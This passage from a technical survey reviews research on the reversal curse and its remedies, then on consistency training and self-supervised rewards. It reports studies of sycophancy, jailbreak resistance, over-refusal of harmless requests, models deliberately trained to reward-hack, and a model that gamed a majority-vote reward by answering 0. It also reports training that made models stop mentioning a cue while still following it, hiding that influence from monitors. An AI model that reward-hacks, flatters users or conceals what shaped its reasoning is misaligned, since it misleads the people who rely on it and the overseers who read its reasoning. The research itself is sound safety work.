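|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0.0 | 89.7 | 99.0 |
| Description first | 4.0 | 6.0 | 70.0 |

For description-first facts, the model has to write out a whole description, which only segment reversal keeps in readable pieces.

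Gains on real facts were much smaller. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained models with 1.4 billion parameters and asked them to name the celebrity child of a given parent. The ordinary model named the child within ten attempts on 3.9 percent of questions, compared with 10.4 percent for a model trained partly on reversed text with names kept intact. In a separate test on artificial biographies, models could still almost never identify a person from a birth date alone. In a reversed biography, the name comes after all the other details, so the model learns to predict it from all of them together.

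Segment reversal doubles the number of training tokens for the same text. With the same total computation, a model trained with it averaged 48.8 percent on standard benchmarks, compared with 49.4 percent for an ordinary model trained on twice as much distinct text. An ordinary model trained once on the smaller amount of text averaged 47.5 percent. Reversal is therefore more useful when a developer is short of text than when they are short of computation.

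### Predicting hidden tokens in any position

A developer can instead leave the text in order and change which tokens the model predicts. In masked language modelling, a program hides some tokens and the model predicts them from the text on both sides. If the program hides A in "A is B", the model has to predict A from text that includes B.

Standard language models can learn from a similar exercise. Each training example contains a copy of the sentence with some words hidden, followed by the complete sentence, and the model is trained with the next-token loss on the complete sentence. When A is hidden in the copy, the model already has B in its context when it predicts A.

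*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared both methods with ordinary training. The figures are the percentage of reversed questions answered correctly. In the last column, the program never hid A, the answer to the reversed question, during training.

| Test | Next-token prediction | Masked language modelling | Next-token prediction after a masked copy | Either masked method, A never hidden |
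|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial relations | near 0 | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Nonsense words | near 0 | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Fictional celebrities | near 0 | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

The gains clearly depend on training the model to predict A. The two masked methods are harder to compare with each other because, on the last two tests, one used BERT-Large (340 million parameters) and the other used Gemma-3 (4 billion).

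An older comparison also suggests that the training objective matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, reached about 80 percent on reversed name-first facts, where Llama scored 0. The paper's fine-tuning method, BICO, raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. But Allen-Zhu and Li, cited by Golovneva and colleagues, had found that models like BERT also had the reversal curse. The choice of hidden words may explain part of the disagreement. On the artificial relations, masked language modelling worked reliably only when the program sometimes hid A and sometimes hid B.

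A model may answer correctly in both directions without having connected them. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that internal activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart. A linear classifier also could not tell whether a shift in activations was from a fact to its reverse or to certain other facts. This suggests that the model stores the two directions separately, although they could still be linked in a more complicated way. If they are separate, correcting one could leave the other unchanged. Berglund and colleagues cite a model-editing study by Meng and colleagues in which edits did not carry over to the reverse direction.

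Masked methods also have drawbacks. BERT-style models fill in gaps and are not built to write long text from left to right. Adding a masked copy roughly doubles the length of each training example.

### Masked-diffusion language models

Masked-diffusion language models, such as LLaDA and Dream, use hidden tokens in writing as well as in training. During training, a program picks a masking rate between 0 and 1 and hides each token with that probability. The model learns to restore the hidden tokens. To write, it starts with every position hidden and fills them in over several steps.

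Masked diffusion models suffer less from the reversal curse. The usual explanation, that they see context on both sides, is incomplete. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, point out that filling in a masked A in "A is B" trains the model to predict A to the left of B. The reverse question puts A to the right of B, an arrangement that never occurred in training.

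Their explanation concerns how a Transformer uses position. In a model with one layer, the presence of B adds

α × Y(A, B)

to the score of A at a hidden position. Y(A, B) measures how strongly B suggests A, and α is the attention that the hidden position gives to B. With the position encodings common in current models, word order affects α but not Y. Restoring A in one order increases Y, and the reverse question can use the same Y.

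Suppose training raises Y from 0 to 4, and α is 0.5 in the trained order and 0.3 in the reverse. The score of A then rises by 2 in the trained order, which multiplies its odds by 7.4, and by 1.2 in the reverse, which multiplies them by 3.3. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues proved earlier that training a one-layer left-to-right model on "A is B" strengthens only the link from A to B.

Jeon and colleagues also proved that attention in the two orders is positively correlated, but under assumptions that may not hold in practical models. They found the predicted patterns in trained one-layer models and signs of them in LLaDA and Dream.

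The method is somewhat less efficient per training pass because only the hidden tokens contribute to the loss. On average, these are about half of all tokens if the masking rate is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Generating text also requires repeated passes over all positions, including those still hidden.

### Predicting several tokens or a concept ahead

Multi-token prediction gives the model several output heads, so that it predicts the next token and several after it. At node 7 in the path example, the heads would have to predict 5, 2 and 8 before being given any of them. The edge into 8 makes 2 easy to find, and 2 makes 5 easier to find. The planning step would no longer be the only difficult target.

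Bachmann and Nagarajan tested a version without extra heads. They replaced the true path in the input with identical filler tokens and trained models to predict the whole path. On some of the easier graphs, the models learned the solution, starting with the later nodes. On most graphs, they could not fit even the training examples. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also describes the method as inconsistent, though it counts the successes as evidence that teacher forcing is to blame.

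Multi-token prediction should help less with the reversal curse because its targets still all come after the context. A sentence that puts A before B therefore never trains the model to predict A from B.

A newer approach predicts a summary of the coming tokens as well as the tokens themselves. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 8.9 billion parameters built on the design of Olmo 3. Its first 16 layers turn tokens into vectors, and the model averages every four vectors into one "concept". Another 8 layers predict the next concept from the earlier ones, and the final 16 layers use that prediction to choose the next tokens. The combined loss is

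total loss = L(token) + a L(concept) + b L(codebook),

L(token) = − average of log p(next token | earlier tokens and predicted concepts),

L(concept) = average of |ĉₘ − cₘ|²,

L(codebook) = average of |cₘₛ − dₘₛ|².

Here cₘ is the actual concept for group m, ĉₘ is the predicted concept, and a and b are weights. The model keeps a codebook of reference vectors. It splits each concept into 32 segments, and dₘₛ is the closest of 128 reference vectors to segment s. The codebook loss moves the reference vectors towards the actual concepts. The model builds its predictions by mixing reference vectors, which keeps the predictions within a learned range.

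After the first stage of pretraining on 5.73 trillion tokens, the model averaged 49.0 percent on a broad set of benchmarks, compared with 46.6 for Olmo 3. It reached Olmo 3's final loss with 51 percent of the tokens. Its benchmark lead shrank to 0.6 points after the second stage, and it scored 3.7 points lower than Olmo 3 on the programming problems in HumanEval.

Part of the gain comes from size, since the model has roughly a quarter more layers than Olmo 3 and uses about 6 percent more computation per token. An ordinary model with the same number of layers had slightly lower training loss over the first 200 billion tokens, though it used more computation. Adding the concept loss to an otherwise identical model did improve training. But like multi-token prediction, the concept loss only trains the model to predict what comes later, so the model gets no direct practice at reversing a fact.

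The team also tried three configurations for the second stage, and benchmark scores fell as the training loss improved. They suspect the training text differed too much from the benchmarks.

### Current models and reasoning before answering

Current models can answer many reversed questions, but they still do worse on these than on direct questions. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A direct question asks for the person or thing that comes later in the original text, and a reverse question asks for the one that comes first. They counted a fact as known only if the model usually answered all four questions about it correctly, two direct and two reverse. By this standard, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could not recall 25 to 33 percent of the facts without reasoning first. These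 figures aren't comparable with GPT-4's results on celebrity parents, because many facts on Wikipedia probably appear elsewhere in both orders.

Calderon and colleagues argue that the large models store most of these facts but can't always retrieve them. Given the original text up to the missing name, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro completed 95 to 98 percent of the facts. They also did as well on reverse questions as on direct ones when given four answers to choose from. But neither result shows that the models store the facts in the reverse direction. The completion test uses the original order, and a model could solve the multiple-choice test by checking each option in that order.

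Reasoning before answering may work in a similar way, by letting a model list candidates and check them. In this study, it recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that a model stored but could not recall directly, with the largest gains in difficult cases such as reverse questions and little-known facts. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) studied simple factual questions more generally and found two reasons for such gains. The extra tokens give the model room for more computation regardless of their content, and related facts in the reasoning make the answer easier to retrieve. Invented facts in the reasoning are a risk, and the paper improved accuracy by favouring reasoning without false statements.

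### Data or objective?

Some evidence suggests that the curse comes from the order of the text in the training data. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) argues that next-token prediction has no built-in direction, since models trained entirely on reversed text can learn about as well as ordinary ones. In the controlled experiments of *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly equal. Large text collections state common facts in both orders, which can hide the problem.

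But adding both orders to the training data seems to help only with the facts that appear in both. In the artificial test by Coda-Forno and colleagues, the training data contained both directions for all but 200 of 20,000 facts. Next-token prediction still scored near 0 on the reverse of those 200, while masked language modelling scored 100 percent. The data contained plenty of evidence that the relations were reversible, so missing examples can't be the whole explanation. Whether a model can reverse a fact it has seen in only one order depends on the training objective.

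Rephrasing helps only if it changes the order. The 30 paraphrases in the original experiment all kept the name and description in the same order, and models trained on them did not learn the reverse. Writing reversed versions of every fact takes a lot of work and can make phrases more or less common in the training data than in natural text. It is hardest for rare facts, which are the most likely to appear in only one order, because a developer may not know they are in the training data.

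## Consistency training: agreement across prompts and its side effects

A model's answer can depend on the direction of the question, as in the reversal curse, or on an irrelevant cue. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) argues that developers are unlikely to fix such failures while they specify and test a model's behaviour on one input at a time. Consistency training instead compares the model's answers to related inputs.

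Two studies of the method found different effects on sycophancy. Irpan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used it to make several ordinary models less sycophantic. Africa and Mani, at the UK AI Security Institute, applied it to models they had deliberately trained to misbehave, and sycophancy usually rose.

### Matching outputs or activations

Irpan and colleagues call a plain question or request the clean prompt, and the same text with a misleading cue the wrapped prompt.

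Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier, matches the outputs. Before training, the model writes an answer y to the clean prompt. The loss then makes that answer more likely after the wrapped prompt:

BCT loss = − log p( y | wrapped prompt ).

This is supervised fine-tuning with the usual next-token loss, on targets the model wrote itself. Because cross-entropy is strictly proper, a model trained to the optimum gives each answer the same probability after the wrapped prompt as the starting model gave it after the clean one. Suppose the starting model answers "Canberra" 70 percent of the time when asked plainly for Australia's capital, but only 40 percent of the time when the user suggests Sydney. At the optimum, the trained model answers "Canberra" 70 percent of the time even when the user suggests Sydney. The other 30 percent of its answers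 are still wrong, because the targets contain the same errors.

Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, matches the model's internal state before it starts to answer. At every layer, a language model holds a vector of numbers for each token. The loss is

ACT loss = average of | h(wrapped) − h₀(clean) |²,

where h is the vector in the model being trained and h₀ is the vector for the same token in the starting model. The average covers all layers and the longest stretch of text with which both prompts end. The words in that stretch are identical, but their vectors differ because they also carry information about the earlier text. Training was less stable when the loss covered all positions.

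An experiment suggested that matching activations could work. The team copied activations from the clean prompt into Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, while the model read the wrapped prompt. It then avoided sycophancy 86 percent of the time, up from 49 percent without copying. Copying a single layer raised the figure only to 65 percent.

### Less sycophancy, more refusals

The team trained four open Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They also trained Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger commercial model, with its written reasoning switched off. For sycophancy, the wrapped prompts were questions in which the user favours a wrong option. The test used MMLU questions with a wrong suggestion added. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the model did not choose the suggested option.

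| Model | Before | BCT | ACT | DPO | SFT on older answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 72.0 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 71.9 | 70.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 66.1 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 72.5 | 73.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 73.0 | 81.4 |

The last two columns are baselines. The first is DPO, which trained the model to prefer its answer to the clean prompt over its answer to the wrapped one. The second is SFT on answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model.

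BCT and ACT worked about equally well. BCT changed accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions by less than 2 percentage points in every model, and ACT by at most 2.5. Training on the older answers lowered Gemini's accuracy from 90.3 to 66.4 percent. Fresh answers from the model being trained avoid this problem and follow the developer's current guidelines.

DPO made Gemini more sycophantic. Gemini rarely followed the cue before training, so many of its training pairs may have contained two similar answers. Such pairs caused likelihood displacement in the refusal experiment with DPO, though nobody has shown that likelihood displacement occurred here.

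The team also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that a model answers it. They trained each model on 830 to 1,330 examples of requests that it refused when they were asked plainly but answered when they were disguised. The table shows Gemini's results in percent. The first two tests contain disguised harmful requests, and the last two contain harmless requests that look harmful.

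| Training | Harmful: ClearHarm answered | Harmful: WildguardTest answered | Harmless: XSTest answered | Harmless: WildJailbreak answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| DPO | 3.5 | 8.1 | 83.7 | 63.8 |
| SFT on older answers | 11.2 | 13.9 | 82.6 | 87.5 |

BCT blocked nearly all the harmful requests in ClearHarm but also made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless ones in WildJailbreak. ACT preserved more helpful answers but stopped far fewer attacks. Training on the older answers, this time from Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave a better balance on WildJailbreak than BCT, so fresh data was not always better.

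The rise in refusals is unsurprising because every training target was a refusal. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests with helpful answers would reduce it, and some of their other BCT settings produced fewer refusals with slightly less safety. The two tests that use harmless requests are small, with 86 and 105 prompts, and don't represent ordinary use.

BCT and ACT achieve similar results on sycophancy but change the model in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, while ACT hardly lowered the BCT loss. Using both against jailbreaks worked about as well as using BCT alone, perhaps because the BCT loss dominated the updates.

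### Hiding the influence of a cue

A target written without a cue never mentions it, so BCT can teach a model to stop mentioning the cue without teaching the model to ignore it. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model. They trained with one kind of cue, an argument for a wrong option, and tested that cue and five others on questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

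They then looked only at the questions where adding the cue had switched the model's answer to the suggested option. On these questions, both models mentioned the cue much less often after BCT. Training on two copies of the plain prompt did not have this effect, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause. The drop in mentions matters for safety because people or programs that read a model's reasoning may no longer see what influenced it.

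Imran and colleagues propose matching only how often the model follows the cue. For each question, the model writes 128 answers with the cue and 128 without it. An answer to the prompt with the cue then earns

reward = − (p − p′) (T − p),

where p and p′ are the shares of answers that follow the cue with and without it, and T is 1 if this answer follows it and 0 otherwise. If the shares are 40 and 5 percent, an answer that follows the cue earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other answer earns 0.14. The reward depends only on the chosen option, so the model remains free to discuss the cue.

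Rate matching reduced cue-following less than BCT on the cue used in training. On the other five cues, it did as well as BCT for Llama and better for GPT-OSS. BCT failed to lower GPT-OSS's average cue-following on those five, mainly because it made the model more likely to defend a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation. Rate matching mostly preserved mentions of the cue, though not for GPT-OSS on the cue used in training. It needed 64 questions instead of about 2,000, but the model had to write more than 16,000 answers.

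The team sampled one answer with the cue and one without, so some switches happened by chance. They also counted even indirect references to the cue as mentions, though a monitor that doesn't know the cue might miss them.

Training can also make a model ignore too much, since a user's remark may contain real evidence. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) therefore tests whether models resist unsupported claims and also update on relevant information. Its method changes how much attention the model gives to each kind of text, without training. Compared with the strongest competing method, it made five models follow pressure 18.8 percentage points less often and update 5.5 points more often when a prompt contained both false claims and conflicting information.

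*Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, 2026) uses a reward with separate terms for resisting pressure, using context, keeping a consistent position, avoiding automatic agreement and being factually correct. Training with this reward reduced one kind of sycophancy by up to 17 points, even though the training had not covered that kind. Removing the terms one at a time showed that each governs a different behaviour, so the reward for correctness is still needed alongside the one for keeping a consistent position.

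### 108 models trained to misbehave

Irpan and colleagues kept only prompts on which the model already behaved safely. Africa and Mani studied what happens when the model has a fault that consistency training could reinforce. They fine-tuned open models to show one of four faults.

Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for example by writing code that passes only the known tests. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour after narrow training, in this case on risky financial advice. In the spurious correlation test, models learned to rate restaurant reviews as positive if they mentioned the ambiance. In the sycophancy test, the models learned from about 20 examples to confirm users' correct answers to greatest-common-divisor problems, and then confirmed wrong answers too.

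Five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, each trained with five random seeds, and two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, trained once, make 108 combinations with the four faults. Africa and Mani then applied seven consistency methods in more than 600 runs. Besides ACT and BCT, they used five methods in which the model writes answers to new prompts and then trains on them:

- Self-confidence keeps the answer with the highest average log-probability out of three.
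- Diverse decoding generates three answers in different ways and keeps the one that a separate ranking model prefers.
- Multi-view consistency keeps an answer only if it agrees with the model's answer in another format.
- Self-refinement has the model improve its own draft.
- Self-rewarding has the model grade its answer and adds the grade to the training text.

The table gives the average rate of each fault before consistency training, the share of runs in which that rate fell, and the average change in percentage points. The changes are for the smaller models.

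| Fault | Rate before (%) | Runs in which it fell (%) | Five self-labelling methods | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1 | 63 | −9.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0 | 72 | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3 | 50 | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6 | 25 | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Results varied widely between runs. For instance, diverse decoding lowered reward hacking by 27.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 28.6. Africa and Mani therefore rely mainly on how often a fault decreased, rather than by how much.

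The large effects of ACT and BCT may partly reflect damage to the models. Average MMLU scores after these two methods were 28 and 26 percent, about what guessing would give (25 percent). But the paper's MMLU figures conflict. For the same 482 runs with the other five methods, the paper reports averages of 52 to 53 percent when grouped by method, and 25 to 42 percent when grouped by model. If the damage is real, reward hacking may have fallen because the models were no longer capable of it.

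General safety may also have declined. The average score on StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with harmful requests, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and scores increased in 489 of 494 runs. The main text describes this as a loss of safety, although one passage in the appendix describes it as a gain.

The effect on sycophancy depended heavily on the starting model. The five self-labelling methods raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 percentage points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, but lowered it by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. Africa and Mani recommend addressing sycophancy before consistency training, for example through RLHF, though RLHF can itself increase agreement with false beliefs if the reward is wrong.

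The effects also depended on model size. In the 70-billion-parameter model, emergent misalignment fell in all ten runs, by 22.2 points on average, but reward hacking rose in all ten, by 23.0 points. These results come from only two closely related models with one seed each.

### When choosing the best sample makes a fault worse

Several of these methods generate k answers and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani derive when this selection makes a fault more common. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s is faulty. If η never falls as the score rises, the chosen answer is at least as likely to be faulty as a random one, and this risk never falls as k increases. The reverse holds if η never rises with the score.

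The proof first uses the fact that the highest of k scores tends to be higher than a single score, and more so for larger k. Averaging η over these higher scores then gives a higher risk if η increases with the score and a lower risk if η decreases.

Suppose 30 percent of a model's answers are faulty. If faulty answers always score higher than good ones, the top-scoring answer of three is faulty unless all three are good, so the chance of a faulty pick is 1 − 0.7³, or 66 percent. If faulty answers always score lower, the pick is faulty only when all three are, and the chance is 0.3³, or 3 percent. With ten answers, the 66 percent rises to 97 percent and the 3 percent falls almost to zero. If the score is unrelated to the fault, the chance stays at 30 percent for any number of answers.

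A developer can estimate η before training by scoring a sample of answers and checking which are faulty. In most of Africa and Mani's tests, η varied by less than 10 percentage points between low and high scores. In one test, the share of reward hacking ranged from 47 to 56 percent. Selection alone therefore could not have produced the largest changes they saw.

### Training on the model's own answers

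If selection has little effect, training on self-generated answers must account for much of the change. Africa and Mani tested this on reward hacking in Llama-3.1-8B by varying k, the number of answers to choose from, from 1 to 16. Setting k = 1, which leaves nothing to select, reduced reward hacking most for two of the three methods and came close to the best result for the third. For diverse decoding, choosing among two or four answers increased reward hacking.

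The size of these effects is less clear. Self-rewarding with k = 1 reportedly lowered the rate by 22.0 percent from a starting value of 22.8 percent. This is probably a relative change, because a related experiment reports a 39 percent fall from the same starting value, which would be impossible in percentage points.

That related experiment replaced some labels with ones from other models. Labels from another 8-billion-parameter Llama model reduced reward hacking further, while those from a stronger 70-billion-parameter model nearly removed the benefit, so the source of the labels mattered more than the ability of the model that wrote them.

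A control trained each model on its own greedy answers, with no scoring or selection. Reward hacking fell in 70 percent of the runs and emergent misalignment in 80 percent, about as often as with the consistency methods. One possible reason for these reductions is that a fault may take many forms. Suppose a model solves a task honestly 40 percent of the time and cheats in six different ways, each 10 percent of the time. The honest solution is then the most common single answer, even though most answers cheat.

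This fits Africa and Mani's explanation that consistency training suppresses unstable faults and strengthens stable ones. They compared the labels written by the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models and found that the labels diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of praise and confirmation.

But self-labelling alone doesn't explain all of these effects. Diverse decoding reduced reward hacking by 28.9 points more than the greedy control did on the same models, and BCT by 34.4 points more. The greedy control lowered sycophancy by 0.7 points on average, while four of the five self-labelling methods raised it by 4.2 to 7.8 points. Selection and refinement therefore seem to contribute to the rise in sycophancy, but the evidence is weak because only one of these methods differed significantly from the control in paired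 tests, and most of the methods also sampled more randomly.

The rise in sycophancy does not depend on a model judging itself. When Africa and Mani also tried choosing answers with an external reward model, sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, though the average rise was just 1.5 points.

### Why the studies disagree about sycophancy

The two studies gave methods with the same names to different models, used different targets and measured different behaviour.

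| | Irpan and colleagues | Africa and Mani |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Ordinary models | Models tuned to be sycophantic |
| Prompt pairs | The same question with and without a cue | Differently worded requests about the same numbers |
| BCT target | A sampled answer to the clean prompt | Next-token probabilities at the end of the clean prompt |
| Test | Choosing the suggested wrong option | A judge model decides whether the answer agrees with the user's error |

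Africa and Mani attribute the disagreement to the starting models. Theirs were already sycophantic, so the target answers were often sycophantic too. This may be true of the methods that choose or refine answers, but it explains ACT and BCT less well. The clean prompt in the paper's own example asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 without suggesting an answer, so the model has no mistaken belief to endorse.

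The losses may matter more for those two methods. The paper's main text describes BCT as Irpan and colleagues do, but its appendix gives a loss that compares the model's predictions at the overlapping positions at the end of the two prompts. These positions contain the same question in Irpan and colleagues' pairs, but the prompts in the example about 56 and 21 share almost no wording. Training the model to make the same predictions after unrelated words could damage it without removing the user's influence, which would fit the low MMLU scores.

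The tests could widen the gap. The multiple-choice test counts an answer as non-sycophantic even if the model picks a different wrong option, so a model left unable to calculate by consistency training could still succeed on many questions. In the divisor test, the judge has to classify every answer as agreement or correction, even an incoherent one.

Imran and colleagues applied BCT with sampled answers to the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, without first making it sycophantic, and it followed misleading cues less often. Africa and Mani used the same model as one of their starting points, which suggests that model family does not explain the disagreement. However, the two studies also differed in starting behaviour, target and test. A decisive experiment would train an ordinary and a deliberately sycophantic version of one model with each loss, then give all four resulting models both tests.

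### Majority votes as rewards

Reinforcement learning can also reward agreement directly. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a model answers a question many times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. The most common answer replaces the known solution that RLVR uses. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 from 66.4 to 85.2 percent with a vote among 64 answers.

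A model can improve this much without outside information partly because a wrong vote can still give many correct rewards. Suppose the right answer is 7, and a model's ten answers include 12 twice, 7 once and seven other numbers once each. The vote picks 12, so training wrongly rewards the two 12s and wrongly denies a reward to the 7. The other seven answers are wrong and correctly get no reward, so 70 percent of the rewards are right. If nine answers were 12 and one was 7, every reward would be wrong.

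*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* adds a second reason. The errors from wrong votes pushed the weights in unrelated directions on different questions, much like random rewards, so they largely cancelled. The updates from correct answers shared a direction, which dominated after a few dozen questions. According to the paper, the method should fail when many questions share an error, as with a common misconception, or when training repeats the same questions until their errors accumulate.

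*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, training on this reward drives the probability of the most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. In the Australian example, that answer is "Sydney" if the program compares whole answers. If it groups answers by city, Sydney and Canberra tie, and the model could learn whichever city appears more often in the early samples.

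### Cases where agreement rose without accuracy

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found across several benchmarks that the majority answer is wrong more often on harder questions. Rewarding a wrong answer also makes it more common in the next vote.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained on AIME 2025 problems where its majority answers were almost always wrong. The share of samples that agreed with the majority approached 100 percent, while accuracy fell to zero. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports a milder case, in which Qwen2.5-7B was trained on AIME 2024 problems. Agreement grew much faster when the training signal came from voting than when it came from the true answers, but accuracy did not improve correspondingly.

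A model can also make its samples agree by giving a final answer that ignores the question. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B was trained on science questions with a majority-vote reward. After 846 steps, it calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave its final answer as 0. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel after deriving the correct formula. All its samples gave the same answer, so they earned the full reward. The model had the right answers in its reasoning and still learned to replace them, so wrong votes alone did not cause this failure.

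Developers can detect such failures by comparing the average voting reward with the reward the same answers would earn from a correct checker. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) treats a growing gap between the two as a sign of reward hacking. The comparison requires some questions with known answers, even if training uses none.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes several safeguards. One, Co-Rewarding, checks for agreement across related questions and takes its labels from a slowly updated copy of the model. Another, TTRL-Guard, intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the votes. These measures slow the feedback, but the reward still comes from the model's own answers.

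### Labels that fit together

Other methods select judgements that fit together across many questions, instead of repeating one question. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. These labels can then replace human labels in fine-tuning.

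Logical consistency alone can't determine which labels are correct. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" can't both be true, but labelling only the second as true is still consistent. ICM therefore also measures how well the pretrained model predicts each label given all the others. Labels that follow a concept the model has already learned, such as mathematical correctness, should score well.

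The paper reports that ICM matched or exceeded human supervision in realistic settings. The team also used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels, and the assistant performed about as well as one trained with human supervision. This result is more relevant to current practice than the experiments on small models, but a comparison of overall performance could miss specific faults.

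*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) connects such methods to next-token prediction. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours across contexts, and shows how ICM and related methods optimize for it. In this theory, the pretrained model acts as a prior that favours simple, compatible sets of answers, which helps prevent overfitting when labels are scarce. It makes a good prior because it is the best available approximation to the process that produced the data.

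The labels can still follow the wrong concept. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that a dataset may contain a feature that people can't detect but that stands out more to the model than truth does. An earlier method that separates contradictory statements in a model's activations failed in this way. If the feature that stood out most were how often people repeat a claim, the labels could predict one another very well and still mark "Sydney" as true.
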